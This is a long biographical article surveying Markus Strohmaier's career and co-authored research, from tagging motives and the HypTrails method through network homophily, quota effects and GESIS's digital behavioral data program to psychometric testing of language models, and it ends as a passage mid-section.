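# Markus Strohmaier: a career from web science in Graz to computational social science in Mannheim and at GESIS

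## From Graz to Koblenz and GESIS: web science and the move to social questions, up to 2017

Markus Strohmaier is a computer scientist who studies how people behave by analyzing the records they leave online. His field, computational social science, uses computational methods and large datasets to study social behavior. He holds the Chair of Data Science in the Economic and Social Sciences at the University of Mannheim and is Scientific Coordinator for Digital Behavioral Data at GESIS, the Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences. GESIS is a German research and service institute for social scientists, funded by the federal research ministry and the German states. Nearly everything Strohmaier publishes has several authors, so the credit for most findings belongs to whole groups. His name often comes last, the place computer scientists commonly give to the senior member of a team.

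The University of Mannheim's *Prof. Dr. Markus Strohmaier* profile, the University of Mannheim announcement of his appointment and the Complexity Science Hub's *Markus Strohmaier* page together give this sequence of posts:

- 2004: doctorate, Graz University of Technology, Austria
- after the doctorate: postdoctoral researcher, University of Toronto
- 2007–2013: assistant professor, Graz University of Technology
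- 2010–2011: visiting scientist at PARC, the research center that Xerox founded in Palo Alto
- 2011–2012: visiting assistant professor, Stanford University
- 2013–2017: professor of web science, University of Koblenz-Landau, and founder and scientific director of the Computational Social Science department at GESIS
- 2017–2021: Chair for Computational Social Sciences and Humanities, RWTH Aachen University
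- since 2017: Scientific Coordinator for Digital Behavioral Data, GESIS
- since January 2022: Chair of Data Science in the Economic and Social Sciences, University of Mannheim

Strohmaier's doctoral thesis, published as the book *B-KIDE* (2005), presents a framework and a software tool for planning a company's "knowledge infrastructure" around its business processes. It had little to do with the public's use of the web. He had outlined the problem earlier, at the Know-Center in Graz, in *Designing Business Process Oriented Knowledge Infrastructures*, which argues that knowledge is the main resource of many organizations, so the systems that manage it should follow the work that creates value.

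By 2008 he was working on what people do with information on the open web. The Graz University of Technology research record lists two projects he managed with funding from the Austrian Science Fund. The first, from January 2008 to June 2010, was about capturing what users intend when they search. The second, from November 2011 to October 2013, was titled "Pragmatics and semantics in social tagging systems". Pragmatics here means how people use a word, and semantics means what the word means. Much of the Graz research was about how the two are related.

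### Why people tag

Tagging was popular on the web in the 2000s. Users of the bookmarking site Delicious or the photo site Flickr attached keywords of their choice to links and pictures. Researchers called the pooled keywords a folksonomy, a classification that nobody had designed. Computer scientists hoped to use it to improve search engines or to extract concept hierarchies from it. Whether that works depends partly on why people tag, which earlier researchers had studied through interviews, surveys and expert judgment. In *Understanding why users tag*, Strohmaier, Körner and Kern (2012) tried to infer users' motives from how they tagged.

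They adopted a distinction between two motives for tagging. Categorizers tag items to browse them later, so they keep a small, stable set of labels that work like folders ("trip_to_Vienna"). Describers tag items to search for them later, and add whatever words fit. Most people do some of both, so the team built a scale from two measures, neither of which depends on what the tags mean.

One measure is the share of a user's tags that the user rarely applies. What counts as rare depends on the user. If someone's most-used tag is on 300 bookmarks, any tag on three or fewer is rare. Describers should have many of these orphan tags, and categorizers should have few, because a category with only one item is useless to them.

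The other measure treats tags as a code for finding items again. It uses conditional entropy, the uncertainty (in bits) about which item is meant once the tag is known. Suppose a user has 100 bookmarks with one tag each. If ten tags cover ten bookmarks each, knowing the tag leaves ten candidates, or 3.3 bits. If one tag covers 91 bookmarks and nine tags cover one each, the average uncertainty rises to 5.9 bits. The score is the excess over an ideal categorizer's entropy, divided by that ideal entropy, so it is 0 in the first case and about 0.78 in the second. The average of the two measures shows where each user falls between categorizing and describing.

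The team built a reference group for each end of the scale. Descriptive labels from an online image-labeling game represented pure describers, and Flickr users' photo albums, with each album treated as a tag, represented pure categorizers. The team then scored seven datasets of real tagging from Delicious, Flickr, CiteULike and other services. The whole collection held 3,986 complete tagging histories, 1,709 of them in the two reference groups. Real users mostly fell between the extremes and varied widely both within and between services. An outside judge sorted the tag clouds of the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring Delicious users into two groups and agreed with the scores every time. This is a weak test because it used only one judge and left out users with intermediate scores.

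The more consequential result is that describers agreed more often on tags than categorizers did. Strohmaier and colleagues split the Delicious users into two equal groups at a combined score of 0.5514 and took the 500 most popular bookmarked pages. For each page, they counted the tags that more than 30% of a group's users had chosen. Describers had more such tags on 471 pages (94.2%), categorizers had more on 5, and the two groups tied on 24. Other thresholds also favored describers, although above 70% most pages were ties. A search engine built on tags may therefore work better with the describers' half of the data.

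The size of that gap is uncertain. The score counts tags, so a group whose members attach more tags to each page has more chances to clear the threshold. On CiteULike, a service for scientific papers with far fewer overlapping tags, the same analysis gave somewhat conflicting results. The study also covers only public bookmarks and users with at least 500 tagged items each. The team did test whether the method works with less history. With 100 items instead of 500, it put 77 of 100 Delicious users in the same half as the full record did.

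### A department for computer scientists at a social science institute

The visits to California overlapped with this work. The GESIS list of his publications includes papers from 2013 on with the Stanford researchers Mark Musen, Natalya Noy and Tania Tudorache. They are about how groups of experts jointly write ontologies, the formal vocabularies that computers use to organize a field such as medicine. The title of one paper, "How ontologies are made", mentions the "hidden social dynamics" behind such projects, so he was already interested in how people cooperate before he changed institutions.

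In 2013 Strohmaier became professor of web science at Koblenz-Landau and founded the Computational Social Science department at GESIS. The two jobs were linked from the start. GESIS (2013) advertised two doctoral positions in the new department in Cologne in collaboration with Koblenz's institute for web science. It was looking for computer scientists, which was unusual for a social science institute, where the normal instrument is the survey. Survey researchers decide what to ask and whom to ask. The department instead worked with "organic data", a term that Weber, Wagner and colleagues use in *Computational Social Science for the World Wide Web (CSSW3)*, a conference tutorial Strohmaier co-taught, for data that can be found on the web but that nobody designed for research. Such data are plentiful, but there is no guarantee about whom they represent or what produced them. In *Challenges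 and Opportunities for Computational Social Science* (2014), Strohmaier and Maria Zens set out the field's prospects for planners of research infrastructure.

The prizes listed on Strohmaier's Mannheim profile for papers he co-authored reflect how quickly his topics changed. In 2014, a study of how political parties converse on Twitter won a best paper award at a social media conference. In 2015, a comparison of 31 European food cultures through Wikipedia won another best paper award, and a study of voting and power in LiquidFeedback, the online decision system of Germany's Pirate Party, received an honorable mention.

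### HypTrails: comparing explanations of what people do next

*HypTrails* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known method of these years and won a best paper award at the World Wide Web conference in Florence in 2015. Strohmaier wrote it with three recurring co-authors: Philipp Singer (then at GESIS and Graz), Denis Helic (Graz) and Andreas Hotho (Würzburg). The paper deals with the trails that people leave online, such as the pages they click through, the restaurants they review one after another or the songs they play. Researchers had proposed many explanations for such sequences, for instance that people move to related pages or to nearby restaurants, but they lacked a common way to compare how well these explanations fit a given set of trails.

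The team models a trail as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current position. Each page has a set of unknown probabilities, one for each page that could come next. A hypothesis is a belief about these probabilities, and a researcher writes it as a table with larger numbers for the transitions it favors. If the hypothesis is that people review restaurants close to the last one they reviewed, the entries would measure how close the restaurants are to each other.

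The table then becomes a prior, the Bayesian term for what one believes before seeing the data. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over all possible sets of next-step probabilities. Its parameters act as pseudo-counts, or counts of imaginary clicks. To set them, Singer and colleagues adapted a procedure in which experts place casino chips on a grid. Every transition gets one chip, so that none is treated as impossible, and the remaining chips are distributed in proportion to the numbers in the table. The paper's example has five restaurants, which gives 25 possible transitions, and 50 chips. After each transition gets one chip, 25 are left. Rounding the proportional shares down to whole numbers assigns 22 of these, and the last three go to the transitions with the largest remainders, with ties broken at random. Rival hypotheses must receive the same total number of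 chips, because a hypothesis with more chips is expressed with more confidence and the comparison would be uneven.

The last step is to ask how probable the observed clicks were under each hypothesis, averaged over all the next-step probabilities that the prior allows. This average is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. For a single page it is

B(α + n) / B(α)

where α is the list of pseudo-counts, n the list of observed clicks, and B the beta function. For two options and whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a−1)!(b−1)!/(a+b−1)!. The evidence for a whole dataset is the product over all pages.

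For example, users might click ten times on a page that links to B and C, eight times on B and twice on C. Each hypothesis gets six chips, with one placed on each link and four free. If a hypothesis favors B, three of the free chips go on B and one on C, so α = (4, 2). If it is uniform, two go on each, so α = (3, 3).

- Favoring B: B(12, 4) / B(4, 2) = 0.00366
- Uniform: B(11, 5) / B(3, 3) = 0.00200

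The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is about 1.83 in favor of the first hypothesis. A hypothesis that favored C, with α = (2, 4), would give the clicks a probability of only 0.00067. These probabilities are all small because each is for one exact sequence of ten clicks, and only their ratios matter. The team uses a scale by the statisticians Kass and Raftery, on which a factor of 1.83 is hardly worth mentioning. But factors multiply across pages, so a hundred pages with the same pattern would give a factor of about 10^26, which is why every comparison in the paper is "decisive".

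HypTrails expresses each hypothesis as a prior, so it benefits from the sensitivity to priors that statisticians often criticize in Bayes factors. The team first tested the method on artificial trails through a network of 10,000 nodes, where they knew the rule behind each trail (a random link, a popular target or a random jump). In all three cases the right hypothesis had the highest evidence. They then used real data, with the uniform hypothesis as a baseline that any serious explanation should beat.

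| Data | Trails | Highest evidence | Lower evidence than the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikigame (players click from one Wikipedia page to a target page) | 1,799,015 | players follow existing links | players stay on the same page, except when the hypothesis has few chips |
| Yelp (businesses that one user reviews in turn) | 125,365 | the next business is nearby | the next business is in a similar category; the same business again |
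| Last.fm (songs that one user plays in a day) | 275 | the next song is by the same artist | the next song is from a similar year; the same song again |

The Wikigame result was close to certain in advance, because the rules allow players to move only by clicking links. The failure of the category hypothesis on Yelp is more interesting, because one would naturally expect someone who reviews a restaurant to review another restaurant next. That hypothesis relied on the overlap between Yelp's category labels, and a different encoding of the same idea might do better. Singer and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure about such choices to enter each version as a separate hypothesis. The method only ranks the explanations that researchers give it, and its model ignores everything before the current step. According to the publication list at GESIS, two extensions followed in 2017. MixedTrails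 handles data in which different groups behave differently, and JANUS applies the approach to the formation of ties in networks.

### Women and men on Wikipedia

HypTrails is a tool that can also be used on questions with no social content. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015), published the same year, best represents the department's turn to social questions. It examined whether the fact that most Wikipedia editors are men shows in the site's biographies. Claudia Wagner, the first author, worked at GESIS and Koblenz like Strohmaier and became one of his most frequent co-authors. Of the paper's other authors, David Garcia was at ETH Zurich and Mohsen Jadidi at GESIS.

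The team took three outside lists of notable people and checked what share of the women and of the men on each list had a Wikipedia article. Simply counting the articles about women would not show whether Wikipedia was more likely to leave women out, because historical records include fewer famous women. The largest list, from the open database Freebase, led to 109,481 articles, 12,685 of them about women. The team ran the check on six language editions: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian.

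Wikipedia did well on this test. In most editions, women were slightly more likely than men to have an article, though the difference was not significant. Women's articles were also longer, with a median of 458 words compared with 412 for men among the people on the Freebase list. The English front page had featured a slightly larger share of the men than of the women, but this difference was not significant either.

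The differences were in the articles themselves. Wagner and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from an article's words alone whether it was about a woman or a man, and native speakers sorted the 150 most predictive words in each language. Between 23% and 32% of the words that predicted a woman were about gender, romantic relationships or family. For men the figure was between 0% and 4%, and the predictive English words were stems such as "basebal" and "infantri". In English, the stem of "divorced" was 4.4 times as frequent in articles about women as in articles about men, and "husband" was 9.2 times as frequent. These ratios compare rates within each group, so with more than seven men for every woman on the Freebase list, most articles that mention a divorce would still be about men.

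The links between articles were also uneven. The team compared the chance that a link from a woman's article leads to a man's with the overall chance that any link leads to a man's, and did the same in the other direction. Articles tended to link to people of the same gender, and men's articles linked to women less than women's articles linked to men, after correcting for the larger number of men. This pattern held in all six editions and disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the genders or rewired the links, 10,000 times each. Men's articles also received more links in every edition except the Spanish. Since search and recommendation systems rank pages partly by their links, this could make women harder to find. As a simple fix, the researchers suggest that if a woman's article links to her husband's, his should link back.

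The causes are much less clear. Wagner and colleagues think the editors' narrow demographics and the way the media portray women more likely explain the wording, and historical inequality the links, but they did not test either explanation. They did compare their ranking of the six languages with a World Economic Forum ranking of gender inequality. The correlation was 0.89 for coverage, 0.37 for links and 0.09 for wording, which fits their interpretation, although six data points are weak evidence.

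The team acknowledges that the reassuring result about coverage also has a weakness. If the outside lists include moderately famous men but only very famous women, equal coverage would hide a higher bar for women. A follow-up, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), examines whether Wikipedians apply the same threshold of notability to men and women. In 2017 Wagner, Garcia and Strohmaier turned from Wikipedia to paid work, publishing a study with Aniko Hannak, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of bias on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two websites where freelancers find jobs.

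## Aachen and the digital behavioral data program at GESIS, from 2017

When Strohmaier moved to RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany, his role at GESIS also changed from department director to scientific coordinator. His chair in Aachen developed algorithms for disciplines that had growing amounts of data about social life but few tools for handling them. The university's *Research* page describes two groups of methods, one for texts and one for networks and sequences, such as the series of websites a person visits. HypTrails is one example from the second group.

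According to the Complexity Science Hub, Strohmaier was also editor in chief of EPJ Data Science from 2018 to 2022. The journal publishes research that studies people's digital "tracks" in their own right. Ingmar Weber of the Qatar Computing Research Institute joined him as co-editor in January 2021, as EPJ announced.

### How a preference for one's own group can hide a minority

The Wikipedia study had found that biographies tend to link to people of the same gender. Sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily. In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) examined how it affects minorities. This matters because search engines, recommender systems and hiring tools often rank people by their position in a network.

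The team's model builds a network one person at a time. Each newcomer makes a fixed number of links, and the chance of linking to a particular person is proportional to

h × k

where k is the number of links that person already has and h is the newcomer's preference for that person's group. If the preference for one's own group is 0.8, the preference for the other group is 0.2. At 0.5 groups make no difference.

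Suppose a newcomer with an in-group preference of 0.8 is choosing between two candidates, one from each group, each with 10 links. The weights are 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the newcomer chooses the member of their own group four times out of five. If the candidate from the other group had 40 links, the weights would be equal. A candidate's popularity can therefore cancel out the newcomer's preference, which is bad for a minority.

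In a network where 20% of people belong to the minority and everyone prefers their own group four to one (a preference of 0.8), most newcomers come from the majority and link to other majority members, who become popular. The paper's equations imply that majority newcomers send only about 5% of their links to the minority. Minority newcomers send 56% of theirs to the majority, despite preferring their own group, because the majority has so many well-connected people. Overall, the minority gets about 16% of all link ends (each link has two). The gap is wider at the top of the ranking. While the network grows a hundredfold, an early majority member's links multiply about 11 times and an early minority member's only about 6 times.

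The disadvantage does not simply grow with homophily:

| In-group preference | Link ends held by a 20% minority |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone links only to the other group) | 50% |
| 0.5 (groups make no difference) | 20% |
| 0.8 | about 16% |
| 1 (everyone links only to their own group) | 20% |

When people seek out the other group, the majority links to the few minority members, who each have on average four times as many links as a majority member. At the other extreme, when people link only to their own group, the two groups no longer compete for links, so the minority regains its proportional share but loses contact with the majority. When Karimi and colleagues simulated the spread of news, the time news took to pass between the groups rose steeply once the preference for one's own group reached about 0.9.

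They then compared the model with four real networks. In Brazilian data on sex workers and their clients, and in data from a Swedish dating site, most or all links were between the two groups, and the smaller group was overrepresented among the best-connected people. Among 280,200 computer scientists who publish together, the in-group preference was 0.57 for women and 0.56 for men, and women, 22% of the total, were slightly underrepresented among the best-connected. The smaller group was far below its share only in a network of 1,853 physics articles that cite each other, where the smaller of two subfields had an in-group preference of 0.8 and the larger one 1.0.

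So the clearest real example of a hidden minority is a set of papers. The claim that the effect is large among people still rests mostly on the model, which assumes that all members of a group are equally sociable and ignores the direction of links.

As a remedy, Karimi and colleagues suggest more contact between groups, more networking by the minority, or a correction to the ranking itself. In one example with a preference of 0.8, a ranking system that would normally require 20 links would instead require 14 for the minority and 22 for the majority. *Stronger together* (2024) examines when ties within a minority harm it and introduces the term "homophily trap" for such cases.

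### Misjudging how large a group is

The same model explains a common error of judgment. People estimating how many others smoke or give to charity tend to think of their acquaintances, who are not a random sample. In the network above, minority members make up 54% of the minority's contacts but only 9% of the majority's. If both groups took their contacts as typical, the minority would believe it was more than half of society, and the majority would estimate the minority at less than half its true size.

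In *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) define perception bias as the ratio of a group's perceived share to its true share. The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2019. Psychologists had long known that people overestimate how common their own views are (false consensus) and sometimes underestimate it (false uniqueness), and had often attributed this to motives such as wishful thinking. Lee and colleagues showed that biased samples of acquaintances are enough to produce both errors. The minority overestimates its own share and the majority underestimates the minority's share when people mix mainly with their own group, and both errors reverse when they mix mainly with the other group.

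The team surveyed 300 people, about 100 each in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Participants said whether they had certain attributes and how common these were among their contacts and in the country. National surveys supplied the true figures. In all three countries, people whose contacts resembled them made the errors that the model predicts for homophilic networks, and the errors were larger for smaller minorities.

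This supports the theory only in part. Participants estimated both their own contacts and the country as a whole, so someone who misjudged one may have misjudged the other in the same way. The German sample was also 86% male. Participants sometimes overestimated small minorities where the model predicts underestimation. Lee and colleagues suspect random error, which pushes guesses about rare things upward because nobody can guess below zero.

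They also used six real networks to calculate what people would believe if they judged only by their contacts. The model matched these figures well once each group had its own level of homophily. Separate levels mattered most for the programming site GitHub, where women were about 6% of users. In further simulations, people improved their estimates by averaging them with their friends' estimates, but only in networks where most ties cross group lines, because friends in homophilic networks share the same biases.

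### A quota that backfires

In *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*, Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021) constructed a case in which a quota meant to help a group disadvantaged by rankings hurts the people who need it most.

Each candidate is either green or orange and either a star or a circle. True quality has the same distribution in all four groups, but the evaluators overrate green candidates by half a standard deviation and underrate stars by one and a half. Four out of five green candidates are stars, so green candidates look weaker on average even though their color helps them. An institution that keeps statistics only on color will see too few green candidates among those selected and introduce a quota for them.

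If the institution selects the top 20%, a fair process would give everyone a 20% chance. The model instead gives these chances:

| Group | Share of candidates | Chance without quota | Chance with color quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Green stars | 40% | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Orange stars | 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota helps the most favored group and cuts the worst-off group's already small chance by about a third. Smirnov and colleagues call this the debiasing paradox. They suggest that men who care for children could lose out in a similar way if employers penalize people who care for children and a quota considers only gender.

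The example is less damning for quotas than the paper's title suggests. Green stars, which are also badly underrepresented and four times as numerous as orange stars, gain. The average true quality of those selected, the paper's measure of fairness, also rises slightly, from 1.18 to 1.20 standard deviations above the mean. It falls in other settings, for example when color has no effect and the penalty for stars is very large. The paper has no field data, so it cannot show how often the paradox occurs, but it cites earlier research on a weaker form, in which election quotas for minorities reduced the representation of majority women. Smirnov and colleagues conclude that institutions should consider all relevant attributes and put more effort into addressing the causes of inequality. They acknowledge that with many attributes, some subgroups become too small for a meaningful correction.

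This work continued after Strohmaier moved to Mannheim in 2022. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (2022) examines networks with directed links and finds that when both groups are homophilic, a small minority can be ranked fairly only if it is more homophilic than the majority. The University of Mannheim's *Selected publications* list also includes a 2023 paper on making minorities more visible as a network grows and a 2025 paper on measures of fairness in rankings.

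### Two papers about the field itself

During the Aachen years Strohmaier also co-wrote two papers on how computational social science should work. "Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities" (Lazer, Pentland et al., 2020), published in Science with Strohmaier and Claudia Wagner among its fifteen authors, argues that institutions have not kept up with the field's growth. Universities keep computer scientists and social scientists in separate buildings and tend to undervalue work that crosses disciplines. Companies own much of the data and can withdraw it at any time. The data is also "organic", meaning that it was not created for research, so it has gaps and distortions. Researchers who study how information spreads count retweets because Twitter recorded them, and a user's apparent taste may be the effect of a ranking algorithm.

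The paper makes five recommendations:

- Researchers should keep working with companies, but under enforceable rules. A company must not be able to veto what a paper says.
- The field should build its own secure, shared data infrastructure. One existing example is the Secure Data Center at GESIS.
- Professional associations should write ethical guidelines, and funders should pay for this work. The Human Genome Project spent more than $300 million on its program for ethical, legal and social questions.
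- Universities should appoint people across departments and reward collaboration.
- Researchers should solve practical problems, such as the spread of disease.

The last point is partly tactical, because Lazer and colleagues admit that their plans need money that is "extraordinary by current standards of social science funding", and journal articles alone will not justify it. They also acknowledge the limits of cooperation with companies. Social Science One, a program for sharing Facebook data with academics, struggled to deliver the data despite ample resources.

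In *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, published in Nature, Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) identify three problems with measuring such societies, which human and algorithmic behavior shape together. First, measurements are often poor, since machine learning models can hide the assumptions that connect the data to what researchers want to measure. Second, measurements have consequences. For example, a system that uses arrest records to measure crime may reproduce the inequities of policing. Third, most social theories were developed before algorithms had such influence.

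One of their examples is homophily, which sociologists developed to explain how people choose their friends, for instance at school. On a social media platform, a recommender system suggests many of those friends. The same problem affects the research on minorities, although Wagner and colleagues do not apply it to that work. Karimi's team estimated in-group preference from network links. Where a platform has suggested the links, the estimate combines what users want with what the algorithm showed them, and researchers cannot separate the two using the links alone.

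Wagner and colleagues recommend that researchers document their assumptions, check one kind of data against another, involve the people they measure and consider whether to measure something at all. Some of this advice conflicts. Checking whether a measurement treats groups unequally usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, but privacy may be a reason not to collect that information. Wagner and colleagues leave such trade-offs to be settled case by case, with those who bear the risks having a say.

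### The program and its coordinator

Meanwhile, GESIS was planning the kind of infrastructure that the Science paper calls for. The infrastructure is for digital behavioral data, which GESIS's *Digital Behavioral Data* page defines as digital observations of human and algorithmic behavior. Online platforms record some of these observations, and sensors, for example in smartphones or satellites, record others. The definition includes algorithms because they help determine what people see and do online.

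The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments, rated the proposed expansion "very good". It found GESIS's combination of surveys and digital behavioral data unique in Europe. In GESIS's press release *Zukunftsweisend* (January 2021), Strohmaier said that much work had gone into preparing the idea and welcomed the council's endorsement of its scientific quality and importance for research policy. The federal and state governments have funded the program since January 1, 2022, through a "special purpose grant" from the Leibniz Association, to which GESIS belongs.

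Strohmaier's post as coordinator belongs to the program, which extends across several departments, and is separate from the leadership of the Computational Social Science department. Wagner headed that department in 2021, and by 2025 she and Sebastian Stier were its scientific directors. In the press release, Strohmaier spoke for the proposal and Wagner for her department. GESIS's *New Research Opportunities for the Social Sciences*, an older version of the program's page, lists the scientific coordinator as the contact person and an advisory group of eleven outside professors, including David Garcia, a co-author of the Wikipedia study. The coordinator's role therefore appears to be mainly scientific planning and representation.

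Since 2022 GESIS has built several services. GESIS Panel.dbd is a group of survey participants who also share digital data, and outside researchers can propose studies for it. GESIS Web Tracking records what consenting participants do in their browsers, and GESIS AppKit runs surveys on smartphones. CESSDA, the European association of social science data archives, mentions two more in *GESIS Strengthens Its Role in Digital Behavioural Data Research* (2025). Web Data offers data from large social media platforms, and the Methods Hub is a portal with software and tutorials.

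### Sensors, surveys and the problems of such data

One study from the Computational Social Science group applied these ideas offline. "Combining Sensors and Surveys to Study Social Interactions" (Génois, Zens and colleagues, 2023), with Strohmaier as last author, covers four science conferences. GESIS lists it under its research on new forms of data. Sensors can register encounters that participants would forget to report, and questionnaires can add what sensors cannot detect, such as who the participants are and what they think. With both, researchers can ask which kinds of people meet. Another co-author, the psychologist Clemens Lechner, later worked with Strohmaier on AI psychometrics, the use of psychological tests to describe AI models.

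Sensors make errors too. Wagner and colleagues point to a study that checked sensor records of face-to-face contacts against video recordings, and they call for more such research. The quality of platform data is harder to check. In the GESIS guide *What is Digital Behavioral Data?*, Wagner, Stier and Zens (2025) describe these data as noisy and unstructured, and warn that the data can quickly lose their value when a platform changes. GESIS has responded with guides, consulting and research on data quality. With the University of Mannheim and LMU Munich, it also runs KODAQS, a center that trains social scientists to assess their data.

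Researchers used to download much of their material through interfaces that the platforms provided, but several platforms have since restricted these interfaces, closed them or started charging for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act now obliges platforms to give researchers data, but Wagner, Stier and Zens still see obstacles, such as missing infrastructure for storing the data. GESIS's main response is to ask users to donate their data, since European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Wagner said in 2021 that the planned panel would make GESIS's data less dependent on changes in how people use particular platforms.

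Researchers who collect data from users can study different questions from those who get it from a platform. To learn how a false story spread on X, formerly Twitter, they need the posts and connections of everyone who passed it on, and only the platform has those. With a panel, they can learn which kinds of people saw the story by linking participants' feeds to their survey answers. The results apply to the whole population only if the participants represent it, and people who let researchers track their browsing may differ from those who refuse.

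Participants in the panel and in web tracking give informed consent, which covers their own data but not necessarily other people's. Lazer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that anyone who shares information about themselves also reveals something about the people they know. GESIS researchers have worked on a system for donated WhatsApp chats, which clearly raise this problem because every chat also contains someone else's messages. GESIS has a Secure Data Center for sensitive data and is studying how to preserve social media data so that researchers can use them without exposing the people in them.

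## Mannheim: giving personality and value questionnaires to language models, from 2022

In Mannheim, part of Strohmaier's team began to study language models with methods that psychologists developed for people. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and can process or generate language. Strohmaier's main co-authors were Max Pellert, who first worked in Mannheim and later moved to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Jana Jung, Marlene Lutz and Indira Sen of the University of Mannheim. GESIS contributed questionnaire experts, including Clemens Lechner and Beatrice Rammstedt.

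### Scoring a language model like a person

A psychometric inventory is a standardized questionnaire scored to measure a trait, value or attitude. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) proposed giving such inventories to language models. Researchers had tried intelligence tests on computers since the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test. The new proposal concerned questions about personality, values and beliefs, which have no correct answers.

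The team expects models to pick up such traits by learning patterns from their training texts, which are full of statements that express their writers' values and personalities. These traits could affect a model's output when, for example, a company uses it to screen job applicants. Pellert and colleagues stress that they speak of models' traits metaphorically. They call the models "mere prediction machines" that mimic human traits, and warn against attributing a human mental life to them.

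The study used BERT-type models rather than chatbots. These are an older kind of model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another. The team gave a model each item with each possible answer, such as "agree strongly", and the model returned the probability that the answer follows from the item. They then scored these probabilities by the inventory's usual rules. This method avoids a problem with chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. The team also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because their owner could filter or change the output without telling researchers. It is debatable whether the probabilities from BERT-type models amount to agreement, since the models only rate how well two pieces of text fit together.

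| Inventory | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | six English models with similar, balanced profiles: agreeable, extraverted, low in neuroticism |
| Short Dark Tetrad | manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism | mostly 2 to 3 on a 5-point scale; two models high in narcissism |
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire | basic values, such as achievement and benevolence | low scores on most values; small differences between the "he" and "she" versions |
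| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than among politically moderate Americans |
| Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale | beliefs about what gender and sex are | little affirmation of gender diversity |

The models' moral norms were closer to those of conservatives, who usually put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The largest gender difference in values was in the model DeBERTa, which scored higher on achievement when the questionnaire used "he". One multilingual model scored lower on agreeableness in German than in English, possibly because of the translation or the training texts.

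Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions are untested. In particular, they did not check whether a model's scores predict what it does in practice.

### The group's own test of the idea

Psychologists judge a test mainly by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the results stay when wording or format changes in ways that should not matter, and validity is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

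In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues examined both properties in 17 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these models generate text, the team could present an item with numbered answers and record the number the model generated. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two established inventories of sexism and racism. The team ran each test five times on each model.

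To measure reliability, the team changed small details of the prompts and counted how many answers stayed the same. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test, as one would expect if a model picked answers by their position in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 62% and 86%, depending on the test.

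The team also reworded the items. People may change their answers to reworded items too, so the team recruited 150 Americans for comparison and kept the 144 who passed its attention checks. Most models were within the human range, but this standard is generous because it rules out only extreme outliers. Llama 3.3 70B was within the range even though it gave the same answer to just 41% of the reworded sexism items.

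The first check of validity was whether the tests relate to each other as they do in people. They did:

- Sexism and racism: 0.47
- Respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection): 0.43
- Fairness and hostile sexism: −0.37

With only 17 models these correlations are imprecise, and none of them would pass the usual two-sided test of significance.

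The more important check was of ecological validity, the agreement between test scores and behavior in realistic tasks. For sexism, the task was to write reference letters. Each model wrote 24 letters for a woman named Kelly and 24 for a man named Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The team then counted words that earlier research had linked to stereotypes. Words about ability, leadership and excellence are stereotypically male, and words about warmth and diligence are stereotypically female. For each category the team calculated an odds ratio. If warm words make up 3% of the women's letters and 2% of the men's, it is

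(0.03 / 0.97) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 1.52

For the male categories, the men's letters are in the numerator, so a value above 1 always means that the letters follow the stereotype. A model's sexism score is the average over five categories.

To test for racism, the team had the models recommend neighborhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black, then compared how well-off the neighborhoods were. To test morality, the team had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

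The test scores correlated weakly or negatively with behavior in all of these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth in its letters for women. Within model families, larger models tended to show more racial bias in their housing advice despite lower racism scores. Someone who relied on the questionnaires could therefore choose the more biased model.

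Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training in a way that a request for a letter does not. They recommend tests that are closer to real use but keep the psychological theory behind the inventories.

The letter score is rough. Its list of warm words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more listed words for grammatical reasons alone. This raises every model's score and could affect the ranking, since some models use more pronouns than others. The housing result does not have this problem. Stronger models have appeared since the study, so its exact figures may not hold for current ones.

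### Traits or habits of answering

Meyer, David Garcia (a co-author of the Wikipedia study) and Wulff found a more basic problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), they asked whether models differ in their traits or only in how they use the answer scale.

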